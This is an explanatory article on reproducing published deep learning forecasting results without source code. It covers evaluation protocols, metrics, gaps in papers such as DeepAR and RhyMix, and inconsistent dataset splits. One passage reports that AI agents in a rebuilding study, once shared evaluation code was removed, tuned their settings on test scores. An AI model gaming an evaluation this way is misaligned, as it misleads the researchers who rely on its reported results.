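# Reproducing published deep learning forecasting results when the source code is unavailable

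## What does it mean to reproduce a forecasting result without the code?

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's. A paper that proposes a new neural network for this task usually supports it with a table showing smaller errors than earlier methods on public datasets. If the code has been released, a reader can run it to check the table. Otherwise, the reader has to write the model from the paper's description, train it on the public data and compare the errors. This is slow, and the outcome can be hard to interpret because a difference may come from the paper, the reader's own code, or a detail the paper left out.

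### How forecasters score a model

*TSFLAB* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared toolkit for AI agents that do forecasting research, uses two years of hourly electricity load data for one region of Texas. The data come from the grid operator ERCOT and run from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2026, for a total of 17,520 readings. A model takes the past 168 hours (the lookback, here one week) as input and predicts the next 24 (the horizon, here one day). The lookback and horizon together form a window of 192 consecutive hours. Each window starts one hour after the previous one, so the two share 191 hours.

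The researchers then split the series by date, using the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. On this series, training ends on 23 February 2026, validation ends on 7 May, and the test period is the next 146 days. The network adjusts its weights on training windows only. The validation windows guide choices about the training. Shen and colleagues, for example, allow at most ten passes over the training data and stop early if the validation error has not improved for three passes. Papers report the error on the test windows. Splitting by date matters because neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so a random split would put nearly every test hour into training. Forecasters call it leakage when information from the test period enters training, preprocessing or model choice.

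Before training, researchers usually rescale the series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Computing both on the training part alone avoids a form of leakage that is easy to miss. The protocol consists of the split, the rescaling, the choice of test windows, the error measure, the averaging and the rule for choosing settings. Even small details of it change what goes into the score. For example, the test period above holds 3,313 windows if every window must lie entirely within it, and 3,481 if the first ones may take their lookback from the validation period.

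Three error measures recur. For *n* predicted points, with true values *y* and forecasts *ŷ*, mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE) and normalized deviation (ND) are

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad \mathrm{ND}=\frac{\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|}{\sum_i|y_i|}.$$

In a full benchmark, *n* runs over every test window, every hour of the horizon and every series.

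Suppose the true load over three hours is 10, 12 and 14 gigawatts and the forecast is 11, 12 and 11. The errors are 1, 0 and −3. The MSE is (1 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3.33, the MAE is (1 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1.33, and the ND is 4/36 = 0.11, or 11% of the total load. A second forecast that misses by 1.5 gigawatts every hour has an MSE of 2.25 and an MAE of 1.5. Its MSE is lower even though its MAE is higher, because squaring gives more weight to the first forecast's 3-gigawatt miss.

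Rescaling changes all three numbers. With a training mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the true values become −1, 0 and 1, and the first forecast becomes −0.5, 0 and −0.5. The MSE falls to 0.83 and the MAE to 0.67, while the ND rises to 1.0 because the true values now centre on zero. ND is therefore informative only in original units, whereas most MSE and MAE figures in this literature are computed on rescaled data and have no unit. A reader who rescales differently from the paper will get a different error for the same forecasts.

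### Rerun, rebuild and retest

A researcher can check a published forecast error in three different ways. Rerunning means executing the authors' code on their data. Rebuilding means implementing and training the model using only the paper and public data. Retesting means trying the paper's claim on data or periods the authors did not use.

A rerun tests whether the released files produce the published number. It takes little effort but establishes little else, because any mistake in the code is repeated. Gundersen (2020) writes in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* that when a second team executes the same program on the same hardware, all that has changed is that "someone else pushes a button". For example, the official code of Informer, a forecasting network from 2021, left out the last batch of test windows when it computed the error, and rerunning that code repeats the omission.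 Shen and colleagues note that this mistake influenced the settings of many later studies.

A rebuild tests the written description. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, argues that a scientifically sound and complete paper ought to pass this test. He suggests that a rebuild may fail because the explanation was too thin, the authors omitted a minute detail, or their code did something other than what they wrote. A successful rebuild shows that the result does not depend on a quirk of one team's code, but the result may still depend on the data. The Texas test period runs from May to September, so even a perfect rebuild gives no information about the model's errors in winter, which only a retest can measure. Gundersen makes the same distinction more generally, arguing that repeating an experiment raises trust in its result, but supporting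 the underlying hypothesis takes new and different experiments.

How closely a rebuilt model must match the original depends on what the checker wants to confirm. Gundersen separates the raw outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome, and the conclusion drawn from it. In forecasting, the raw outcome is the list of hourly predictions, and a rebuilt network will almost never match it. Even the original code can give different predictions on another processor or with another seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. The analysis is the error calculated from those predictions. If the published mean squared error is 0.40 and the rebuilt model's is 0.42, the rebuilt model's error is 5% higher. The conclusion, typically that the new model beats the older ones, may or may not still hold, depending on how much higher the older models' errors were.

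Researchers don't agree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a US consensus report, found that some fields use the two terms in directly opposite senses. Computer science has used both conventions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, swapped its two definitions in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Antunes and Hill (2024), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability*, judged that most published work still followed the old definitions. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) use another scheme in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, their report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference. Gundersen uses the two words interchangeably and classifies experiments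 by what the original authors shared.

| Scheme | Rerun | Rebuild | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, until May 2020 | replicated | reproduced | no separate term |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduced | replicated | no separate term |
| National Academies | reproducible | fits neither definition | replicable |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust | replicable or generalisable |
| Gundersen | type R4 (text, code and data) | type R3 (text and data) | type R1 or R2 (no shared data) |

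Rebuilding a model from its paper fits neither of the National Academies' terms, because reproducibility requires the same code and replicability requires new data, while a rebuild uses new code and the same data. Raff calls this "independent reproducibility". Researchers have studied some ways of checking results much more than others. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour by main topic. About 17% concerned running the original authors' code and data, 16% concerned confirming results with different code or data, and only 4% concerned applying the original code to new data, which they consider one of the field's most glaring gaps.

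### How often the code is missing

The best figure for forecasting comes from Shen and colleagues, who found that about one in five of 1,707 forecasting papers posted to the preprint server arXiv since 2020 has a code link.

That figure may understate how many forecasting papers have code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, studied papers accepted at five large machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. They searched the full text for links, tried to download the linked files, and had a language model inspect them. For the 2024 machine learning conferences, they found code for around 50% of papers, while an earlier count based on abstracts alone had found it for 20%. If the forecasting figure also comes from abstracts or listing pages, the true share is higher, probably between a fifth and a half.

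Counting links can also overstate how much code is available. At NeurIPS 2025, Hicsonmez and colleagues flagged 5,066 likely code links, downloaded 2,999 repositories, and found training or test code in 2,608. Some links were dead, some led to other people's tools, and some repositories held only a short introductory file. This may explain part of the difference between their numbers and those in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. It found that the share of empirical papers that document open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. It recorded what the papers document, covered a partly different set of conferences, and excluded purely theoretical papers.

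Hicsonmez and colleagues distinguish three degrees of availability. Some authors release nothing, some release the trained weights (the numbers that the network learned) with inference code, and others release both training and inference code. With only the weights and inference code, a reader can run the network on the test windows and confirm its error, but can't retrain it and can hardly find out what data or training procedure produced the weights. To check the training, the reader still has to reimplement it.

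The distinction also affects the trend. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that code sharing fell markedly in 2025 at all five conferences. The shares below are their counts divided by the number of papers they downloaded.

| Conference | Years compared | Training code | Training or test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (vision) | 2024 to 2025 | 43% to 39% | 46% to 44% |
| ICCV (vision) | 2023 to 2025 | 46% to 35% | 48% to 41% |
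| ICLR (machine learning) | 2024 to 2025 | 49% to 47% | 53% to 53% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 2024 to 2025 | 41% to 39% | 44% to 44% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 2024 to 2025 | 47% to 36% | 51% to 49% |

Training code became rarer everywhere, but code of any kind remained about as common at ICLR and ICML. This trend covers only one year, and the language model that sorted the papers tended to slightly overcount those with code.

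Applied fields, where many forecasting papers appear, share less. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), Ji, Lu and colleagues examined 10,724 articles published in the Transportation Research journals between 2019 and 2024, and found a code repository for 5% of the quantitative ones. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of electricity price forecasting, describes unshared code and datasets as normal. According to the review, researchers therefore often avoid comparing their models with the best published ones, which they would have to rebuild first.

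### Why authors withhold code

Hicsonmez and colleagues list the explanations they have met most often for not releasing code, and accept none of them fully. When researchers say they had no time to clean up the code, they reply that if the software is a mess, the results probably are too. Others say that the person who wrote the code has left, but Hicsonmez and colleagues answer that tidying it was part of that person's job, even if that person was an intern.

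The third explanation is that a company refuses to release its code, for legal or security reasons or to slow down competitors. They argue that either the paper contains enough information for others to rebuild the model, in which case secrecy gains the company only a little time, or it does not, in which case the paper has little scientific value. The argument has some merit, but there are cases in between. A description can be complete enough for a specialist with weeks to spare but useless to everyone else, and then secrecy gains the company much more time. Companies that compromise usually release weights and inference code, sometimes under a binding licence.

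Ji and colleagues also list obstacles specific to transport research, including privacy, security concerns and the many public and private partners who own a stake in the data. These obstacles mostly affect data sharing and are a weak reason for withholding the code of a model trained on a public benchmark.

Conferences mostly let authors decide whether to share code. *GatedLinear* (2026), a forecasting paper that was supplied with code, reprints the NeurIPS checklist. Authors may answer "No" to the checklist's question about open code, and reviewers may not reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. It is unclear whether authors benefit from sharing. Papers with code at the five machine learning and vision conferences receive more than twice as many citations on average, but Ji and colleagues found no significant difference in transport journals.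 Both findings are correlational, and the difference at the conferences may arise because stronger teams share code more often.

### What a published claim contains

Suppose a paper reports that a new network has a test MSE of 0.30 on the Texas series, against 0.33 for the best earlier method, and credits the gain to a new layer. That sentence contains four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

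The simplest claim is that the model in the paper, trained as the paper describes, scores about 0.30. Rebuilding the model tests this directly.

The evaluation protocol also has to be sound. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe researchers who watch the test error during training and stop at a convenient moment, keep the best of several training attempts, or drop difficult test samples. A program may produce an MSE of 0.30 this way, but that figure is a poor guide to its error on next month's data. A faithful rebuild can have the same fault if the paper's recommended settings were chosen using the test data.

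The 0.33 is the score of a baseline, an earlier or simpler method that the new model is compared with, and it also has to be a fair score for that method. Rebuilding only the new model doesn't check this. Researchers who lack the code for a competing method must rebuild it themselves, and the electricity price review warns that they sometimes do so wrongly. Raff and colleagues collect cases from across machine learning in which baselines had been tuned too little, or in which decades-old methods turned out to be competitive when run on larger modern datasets.

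The last thing to check is whether the gain comes from the stated mechanism, here the new layer. Raff and colleagues point to a study of metric learning, in which networks learn to judge how similar two items are. Papers there had introduced their new method together with a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and other modern components that the baselines lacked, which made the gains look larger than they were. For the Texas series, the check is to remove the new layer, keep everything else the same, train again and see how much of the 0.03 gain remains.

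## What does a paper leave the rebuilder to guess?

To rebuild a model, a researcher has to choose a specific value wherever the paper is vague. Much of this guesswork involves routine matters, such as when to stop training, because authors usually describe only the new part of their model in detail.

The examples in this section come from five papers. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes a forecasting model from Amazon whose official code came out only later. *RhyMix* (Shevtekar and Maurya, 2026) combines learned daily and weekly cycles with filters that pick up shorter patterns. *StateFlow* (Gharwi, Dai and Shu, 2026) gives a network a memory of its own recent errors. *Learning to Difference* (Laglil, Hlal and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaRDiff, which learns how much of each past value to subtract from a series before forecasting it. *CoRe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues,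 2026) changes only the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise.

Shen and colleagues chose these four papers as rebuilding exercises for AI agents. None had official code, and each had to give "enough training detail" to be selected. They are therefore probably better specified than the average paper without code.

### How DeepAR works

DeepAR trains one network on many related series at once, such as the hourly electricity use of 370 customers. On that dataset it takes 168 hours as input and predicts the next 24. Its core is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that moves through a series one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers summarising the past. At hour *t* it combines its previous summary *h*, the previous hour's value *z* and the calendar features *x*:

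$$h_t=\mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1},\,z_{t-1},\,x_t).$$

The output is a probability distribution for hour *t* instead of a single number. For real-valued data this is a normal distribution, with a mean and standard deviation computed from the summary:

$$\mu_t=w_\mu^\top h_t+b_\mu,\qquad \sigma_t=\log\left(1+\exp(w_\sigma^\top h_t+b_\sigma)\right).$$

The second formula keeps the standard deviation positive. For counts, such as weekly sales, Salinas and colleagues use a negative binomial distribution instead. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed values as probable as possible. Throughout training, the network receives the true previous value, even within the 24 hours it is learning to predict.

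Because customers differ greatly in size, the model divides each series by a scale factor, equal to one plus the series' average over the lookback, and multiplies its outputs by the same factor. A customer who averages 99 kilowatts has a factor of 100. A reading of 120 enters the network as 1.2, and a predicted mean of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 110 and 10 kilowatts. Training also samples windows with probability proportional to the factor, so this customer appears ten times as often as one with a factor of 10. Uniform sampling would rarely select the few very large series.

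To make a forecast, the LSTM first processes the 168 known hours. It then produces a distribution for the first unknown hour, draws a random value from it, and uses that value as the input for the next hour. After 24 draws it has generated one possible future. It repeats this 200 times, and the median of the 200 values for each hour is the point forecast.

The paper's supplement gives most of the model and training settings. For the electricity data, it specifies three LSTM layers of 40 nodes, 500,000 training windows and the Adam optimizer. It also gives the batch size (64 windows between weight updates) and the learning rate (0.001, which controls the size of each update). A full run took seven hours on a machine with one GPU.

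### From inputs to ensembling

The most basic gaps concern the data. In 2020, *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* listed the most common omissions in electricity price forecasting papers as the exact split between training and test data, the model's inputs, and the dataset itself. It cited 13 papers with at least one of these omissions. The four 2026 papers all use public benchmarks, so they at least identify the dataset.

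A rebuilder needs a full description of the calendar features, and the DeepAR paper gives a good one. Salinas and colleagues encode the hour and the day of the week as increasing numbers, add the age of the series, and rescale all three. Each customer also has an embedding, a learned list of 20 numbers that lets the network treat customers differently.

DeepAR defines *t*₀ as the first hour that the model must predict, but the average in its scale factor runs from hour 1 through *t*₀. This is probably a notation error, but anyone who copies the formula literally will leak the first hour to be predicted into the network's inputs. DeepAR also lets training windows begin before a series' first reading and fills the gap with zeros, without specifying whether those zeros count towards the average.

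Many newer models use RevIN, which rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation and reverses this on the forecast. A rebuilder needs more than the name to reproduce the computation, because the version Shen and colleagues provide has one option to subtract the last value instead of the mean and another to apply a learned multiplier and offset.

Authors tend to describe the architecture most fully, since it is often what they propose, but a published parameter count can show that something is missing. RhyMix has four components that each turn 96 past steps into a 96-step forecast. Their equations contain five weight matrices, because one component uses two. Five 96 × 96 matrices hold 46,080 weights, but Shevtekar and Maurya report only 40,269 parameters for the entire model. Either some matrices share weights, or the equations or the parameter count is wrong, and a rebuilder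 cannot tell which.

StateFlow's discrepancy is much smaller. The equations for its recurrent cell, the unit that updates the network's memory at each step, give 1,921 parameters, while Gharwi and colleagues report 1,922. According to Shen and colleagues, an earlier paper defines part of the cell, which may explain the extra parameter.

The loss is usually explicit, at least as a formula. CoRe's is

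$$L=\alpha L_{\text{graph}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{freq}},$$

where the first part compares relations between series and the second compares the frequencies that make up the forecast and the true values. Lin and colleagues tuned the weight α on validation data, but Shen and colleagues list its value as unspecified. At α = 0 or α = 1 half of the method disappears, so this is a serious gap. In DeepAR the uncertainty is milder. The authors never state outright which distribution they used for electricity, though the normal one follows from their rule for real-valued data.

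When a model trains on only some of the available windows, the rebuilder may have to guess how they were sampled. DeepAR's electricity training data run from 1 January to 1 September 2014, which gives about 2.1 million complete windows across the 370 customers. DeepAR reduces these to 500,000 but doesn't explain whether the weighting by scale factor applies to selecting the 500,000, to drawing batches from them, or to both. Applying it twice would favour large customers roughly in proportion to the square of the factor.

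Descriptions of the optimizer vary widely. Shevtekar and Maurya give the learning rate, its decay schedule, the weight decay and the limit on gradient size, but not the training batch size. They give a batch size of 32 only for their speed and memory tests. Gharwi and colleagues name no optimizer, learning rate or batch size. They report their random seed, 2026, but it is useful only with their program.

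The dropout rate can also be unclear. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. The DeepAR paper never mentions it, so its authors may have used none. RhyMix gives a rate of 0.1 for one component, but its table of alternative settings shows the worst error at 0.1 and the best at 0.05, and the paper states that the defaults are the best or tied for best in every category. The default may therefore be 0.05, or the table may refer to a different component.

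DeepAR uses early stopping but doesn't state the patience, which is the number of passes allowed without improvement. Suppose the validation error reaches a low at pass 8, rises for four passes, and falls to a new low at pass 13. With a patience of 3, training ends at pass 11 and keeps the weights from pass 8, but with a patience of 6, it continues and finds the better weights at pass 13. Shevtekar and Maurya state a patience of 6 and a maximum of 50 passes.

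DeepAR also leaves unclear which data its stopping rule used. For tuning, it trained on 90% of the data before the test period and compared settings on the other 10%. It concedes that non-overlapping time intervals would have been better, which suggests that some windows in the two parts covered some of the same hours. A rebuilder who separates the parts by date will see different validation errors and may stop at a different point. The paper does not explain whether the chosen model was retrained on all the data.

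When a paper reports its tuned settings, a rebuilder can copy them without repeating the search. Salinas and colleagues report theirs, although they don't list the candidates they tried and they set the learning rate by hand. Borrowing missing settings from another study is risky. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* criticises a study of the French market for copying a network's settings from work on a different market with different inputs, without retuning them.

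The last step, ensembling, combines the forecasts of several models. Papers need to distinguish it from averaging the models' scores. Suppose two trained networks miss the same value by +1 and −1. Each has an MSE of 1, so their average MSE is 1, but the average of their forecasts has an MSE of 0. Shevtekar and Maurya average the scores of five runs. Salinas and colleagues don't report how many networks they trained. Their 200 sampled forecasts come from a single network, so they aren't an ensemble.

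If a paper doesn't mention that its results come from an ensemble, a faithful rebuild could look worse than the original. The electricity price review describes two studies that trained the same statistical model on several stretches of history, some of one to four months and some of about two years. The combined forecasts were significantly better than forecasts from the best single stretch, even when the researchers picked that stretch in hindsight.

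### What four 2026 papers leave out

Shen and colleagues recorded the settings that their agents had to supply. The middle column below gives examples of what each paper does state.

| Model | Stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| RhyMix | optimizer, learning rate, patience, loss, number of runs | batch size, sizes of the gates that weight its components |
| StateFlow | layer sizes, activation functions, seed | part of the recurrent cell, optimizer, schedule for its two training stages |
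| AdaRDiff | optimizer, number of passes in each training phase, search grid | the values chosen from the grid |
| CoRe | loss formula, which settings the authors tuned | loss weight, rank, learning rate |

The rank in CoRe is the number of summary series that the loss extracts from the data before comparing them.

AdaRDiff's gap is the easiest to fill. For its smaller datasets, Laglil and colleagues tried three lengths for the stretch of past values to subtract and three sets of starting weights. They also chose whether to use RevIN and whether to apply a constraint that helps keep the forecast stable. They selected from the resulting 36 combinations using validation data, so a rebuilder can repeat the search with 36 training runs. The result may still differ from theirs if several combinations score almost equally well.

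StateFlow is much harder to rebuild because it describes no search that a reader could repeat. Its training has two stages. The first trains part of the network to predict one step ahead, and the second freezes that part and trains another to produce the full forecast. A rebuilder has to choose an optimizer, a learning rate and a stopping point for each stage.

Despite these gaps, the agents came within 10% of the published MSE on 73% of the scheduled results when they had the full toolkit.

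### Rebuilding DeepAR from the paper alone

The blogger behind Telesens started rebuilding DeepAR in PyTorch before Amazon released its own version. He tested it on several datasets, including the electricity data, where he kept the paper's 168-hour lookback and 24-hour horizon.

The blogger replaced the scale factor, "mostly because I didn't quite understand their scaling method". He instead subtracts the mean of each window and divides by its range. His confusion is understandable, because Salinas and colleagues write out the scaling formulas only for the negative binomial distribution. He needed the normal distribution, for which they give just the general instruction to multiply the scale-dependent parameters by the factor.

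His substitute introduced a mistake of its own. If a network predicts a standard deviation of *s* for data divided by a range *r*, the standard deviation in original units is *rs*. The blog multiplies *s* by the square root of *r* instead. For a series with a range of 400 kilowatts and *s* = 0.1, the correct value is 40 kilowatts, but the blog's formula gives 2, which makes the forecast interval 20 times too narrow. The blog converts the mean back to kilowatts correctly, so a measure computed from the mean forecast, such as ND, would not expose the error.

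Other changes were deliberate. During training, he fed the network its own sampled values within the horizon instead of the true values the paper uses, so that he could use the same code for training and forecasting. He also left out the customer embeddings, measured age from the start of the window instead of the start of the series, and made predictions for only 100 of the 370 customers. The paper is clear on all of these points, so a fuller description would not have prevented these changes.

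He did test some of his choices. Adding the age of the series made no significant difference in his experiments. On Beijing air pollution data, he also tried encoding the hour and weekday as sines and cosines, which places 11 p.m. close to 1 a.m., and found little difference in the training loss.

The blogger reports that his rebuilt model's ND on electricity compares favourably with the paper's. But he used fewer customers and a noticeably different model, so this is weak evidence that Amazon's method reproduces the paper's results.

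### One paper, 729 models

Suppose a paper leaves six settings unstated and each has three plausible values. For DeepAR, these might be the patience, the maximum number of passes, the dropout rate, the learning-rate schedule, the limit on gradient size and the method for setting the initial weights. There are then

$$3^6=729$$

candidate models, all consistent with the paper. A seventh such setting raises the number to 2,187. At seven hours per run, training all 729 one after another on the original hardware would take about 213 days.

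Many of the candidates may perform almost identically. Shevtekar and Maurya varied six settings of RhyMix on one dataset and one horizon, and the MSE stayed between 0.360 and 0.367. This is somewhat reassuring, but they changed one setting at a time and tested only 18 of the 3,072 combinations of the values they list, so their results don't show what happens when several guesses are wrong together. They also did not vary the batch size or the gate sizes, which a rebuilder has to guess.

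If the rebuilder chooses by training many candidates and keeping the one with the lowest test error, that error is no longer a fair check against the published result. Suppose the paper reports an MSE of 0.30, but the 729 candidates average 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If their errors vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best one will typically land about 3.1 standard deviations below the average, at 0.299. The rebuilder would report a match, even though a typical model that fits the paper's description has an error 10% higher than the published one.

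Keeping the candidate closest to the published figure is no better, since the rebuilder has then used that figure to select the result that should confirm it. Copying the best values from a paper's own table of alternatives can cause a similar problem. The RhyMix table probably compares settings on test data, because its MSE for the default settings, 0.360, is the same as the main test result for that dataset and horizon.

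A rebuilder should choose the missing settings on validation data, fix them, and only then compute the test error. Shen and colleagues rejected any rebuild that used test results to select its settings. AI agents made this mistake too. When the researchers removed the toolkit's shared training and evaluation code, agents wrote their own and made errors that included tuning on test scores. A rebuilder who can train several candidates should report the test error of every one, because the spread shows how much the result depends on settings that the paper leaves out.

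## Does the public dataset settle what was tested?

Using the same public dataset doesn't guarantee that a rebuilder runs the same test as the authors, even if they guess every missing setting correctly. The dataset's name doesn't specify which rows and series the authors kept, where they split the data, how they rescaled it or which test windows their code scored. Papers often skip these details because they seem standard, but several standards have been in use at the same time.

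### Three splits of the same electricity data

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *N-BEATS* when they compared their new forecasting network with four earlier methods on two public datasets, Electricity (customers' power use) and Traffic (how heavily vehicles occupied stretches of road). Earlier papers had split both datasets at different dates, so Oreshkin and colleagues tried to match all of the splits. The table gives the normalized deviation (ND) for N-BEATS-G, the generic version of their network, and for three of the earlier methods. MatFact is a matrix factorisation method from 2016, and Deep Factors is an Amazon model that came after DeepAR.

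| Dataset | Split | MatFact | DeepAR | Deep Factors | N-BEATS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 September 2014 | 0.16 | 0.07 | – | 0.064 |
| Electricity | 31 March 2014 | – | 0.272 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| Electricity | last 7 days | 0.255 | – | – | 0.171 |
| Traffic | 15 June 2008 | 0.20 | 0.17 | – | 0.114 |
| Traffic | 14 January 2008 | – | 0.296 | 0.225 | 0.230 |
| Traffic | last 7 days | 0.187 | – | – | 0.112 |

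DeepAR's own paper reports an error of 0.07 on Electricity, but the model's error is 0.272, nearly four times as high, on the different split used in the Deep Factors paper. A rebuilt DeepAR that scored 0.07 would look like an exact match or a 74% improvement, depending on which figure it was compared with.

The test dates alone probably don't explain this gap, because N-BEATS-G scores 0.064 and 0.065 on the same two splits. DeepAR may have had less training data. The DeepAR paper used readings from 1 January 2014 onwards, and if the later comparison kept that start date, the March split left three months of training data instead of eight. The Deep Factors paper may also have configured DeepAR differently.

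N-BEATS-G's error rises to 0.171 on the last seven days of Electricity. The dataset covers 2011 to 2014, so these days probably fall between Christmas and New Year, when people don't follow their usual weekly routine. N-BEATS-G is about 9% better than DeepAR on DeepAR's own split, but comparing 0.171 with DeepAR's 0.07 would make it look more than twice as bad.

On Traffic, the January split doubles N-BEATS-G's error. The recordings begin at the start of that month, so a model has less than two weeks of data to train on.

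Baseline scores also differ between papers. MatFact's original paper reports an ND of 0.255 on Electricity, but the DeepAR paper reports 0.16 for the same method. Oreshkin and colleagues suspect that the changed split caused the difference. On Traffic, the DeepAR paper reports a higher ND than the original, 0.20 compared with 0.187.

Published papers were not enough to establish what data MatFact had trained on, so a rebuilder with no repository to consult would have had to guess. Oreshkin and colleagues found an hourly version of Electricity in a GitHub repository that they presumed belonged to MatFact's authors, and they removed the first year from their own training data to match it. They also checked that their hourly values for both datasets agreed with those used for MatFact.

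### The missing days in Traffic

Splitting Traffic by date was even harder because Oreshkin and colleagues first had to work out the date of each record. The dataset's creators say the measurements run from 1 January 2008 to 30 March 2009, excluding public holidays and two days when the sensors failed. They supplied weekday labels, so a missing day should show up as a skipped weekday.

The stated period has 455 days and the data hold 440, so 15 days are missing. But the labels skip at only ten places. Even if 1 January 2008 is also missing, which would leave no visible skip, the data should hold 454 − 10 = 444 days, four more than they do. The recordings may instead have ended on a different date.

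Oreshkin and colleagues settled on a list of 13 public holidays and the two sensor failures, which gives the right total of 440. Only the first six dates on the list, up to 4 July 2008, match the skips in the labels. The remaining skips are more than a day away from any public holiday in San Francisco, where the sensors were.

This uncertainty has little effect on the results above. Both dated splits fall before July 2008, where the dates are reliable, and anyone can find the last seven days without knowing their dates. N-BEATS takes no calendar information, but DeepAR uses the day of the week, so anyone testing it on the later months must choose between the supplied labels and the reconstructed dates, which disagree.

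### One name, several datasets

More recent papers also report results on "Traffic", but they usually use a different dataset. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) surveys small forecasting models and lists the benchmarks that nearly all papers on them use. The Traffic dataset it lists has 862 sensors with 17,544 hourly readings each, or 731 days, so it can't be the 440-day recording that Oreshkin and colleagues used.

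The Electricity dataset has at least two versions. Salinas and colleagues trained DeepAR on 370 customers, whereas the version that Ait Yahia and colleagues describe has 321. Leaving out 49 customers could change the measured error considerably. If those customers had more erratic consumption, and a model had an MSE of 0.50 on them and 0.16 on the other 321, its MSE over all 370 would be 0.205, which is 28% higher than on the 321 alone. ND would change by a different amount, because it gives more weight to large customers.

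Researchers sometimes use different portions of the same file. ETTh1, one of the most common benchmarks, records the oil temperature and loads of an electricity transformer every hour. The file has 17,420 rows, but the usual split covers only the first 20 months, with 12 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The example code for the library pytorch-timeseries counts every month as 30 days, so training ends at row 8,640, validation at 11,520 and testing at 14,400. The last 3,020 rows, about 17% of the file, are unused.

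Papers often shorten this split to 6:2:2. Someone reproducing the model who applies that ratio to the whole file will train on the first 10,452 rows and test on rows 13,937 to 17,420. That test period overlaps the original one by only 464 hours, or about 19 days, although both teams would describe their split as 6:2:2.

Teams can also compute different hourly values from the same readings. Electricity's original readings come every 15 minutes, and Oreshkin and colleagues summed the four in each hour. For Traffic they took the mean, which makes sense for an occupancy rate. If another team averages the electricity readings, its hourly values will be a quarter as large. For equally good forecasts, its MAE in original units will also be a quarter as large, and its MSE one sixteenth. ND doesn't change, because the errors and the true values shrink by the same factor. Errors computed after dividing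 the data by its standard deviation don't change either.

A one-hour difference in the time labels is also enough to rule out an exact match. Oreshkin and colleagues labelled each hour by its end, so the readings from just after midnight to 1 a.m. became 01:00. Labelling by the start instead moves every split by an hour and shifts the hour of the day that a model like DeepAR receives as input.

Two papers that use the same rows and split may still give their models different amounts of history. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the published logs of CycleNet, a small model that learns repeating cycles. On the newer Traffic dataset, its MSE falls 16%, from 0.486 with a lookback of 96 hours to 0.406 with 720. The shorter lookback covers less than a week. On ETTh1, though, CycleNet does best with 336 hours, so more history doesn't always help.

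One response is to start again with new data. *It's TIME*, a 2026 benchmark paper, criticises existing benchmarks for reusing old sources without rigorous quality checks, and introduces 50 new datasets with 98 forecasting tasks. These won't settle what older papers tested, and the same problem will arise if later papers split or rescale the new datasets differently.

### Scaling and averaging

The training mean used in rescaling cancels when researchers subtract the forecast from the true value, but the training standard deviation still affects the score.

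ETTh1 shows how much this matters. Its target, the oil temperature, has a standard deviation of 9.18 in the training period and 3.15 in the test period. If a forecast misses by 2 degrees every hour, its MSE is

$$\left(\frac{2}{9.18}\right)^2=0.047\qquad\text{or}\qquad\left(\frac{2}{3.15}\right)^2=0.403,$$

depending on which of the two the researcher divides by. Using the test value multiplies the MSE by (9.18/3.15)², or about 8.5, and the MAE by about 2.9. An error this large is at least easy to notice. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole series, which also leaks information from the test period, would usually change the score less and be harder to spot.

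The error measure itself can have several versions. Forecasting competitions often use the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, which divides each error by the size of the true value and the forecast together:

$$\mathrm{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{|y_i|+|\hat y_i|},$$

where *H* is the horizon. For the M3 competition, a collection of 3,003 mostly business and economic series, Oreshkin and colleagues used an earlier version with *y* + *ŷ* in the denominator and no absolute values. The two agree whenever the true value and the forecast are both positive. If the true value is 2 and the forecast is −3, the first version gives 200 and the earlier one gives −1,000, so a terrible forecast would improve the average.

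Papers can also use different names for the same metric. The Amazon papers report p50 loss, which Oreshkin and colleagues treat as equal to ND.

The way errors are averaged causes a subtler problem. M3 contains yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series, with forecast horizons from 6 to 18 steps. The competition averages errors over every predicted step, so a monthly series with 18 steps counts three times as much as a yearly one with 6. Averaged this way, N-BEATS-G has an sMAPE of 12.47, and EXP, the best earlier method in the comparison, has 12.71.

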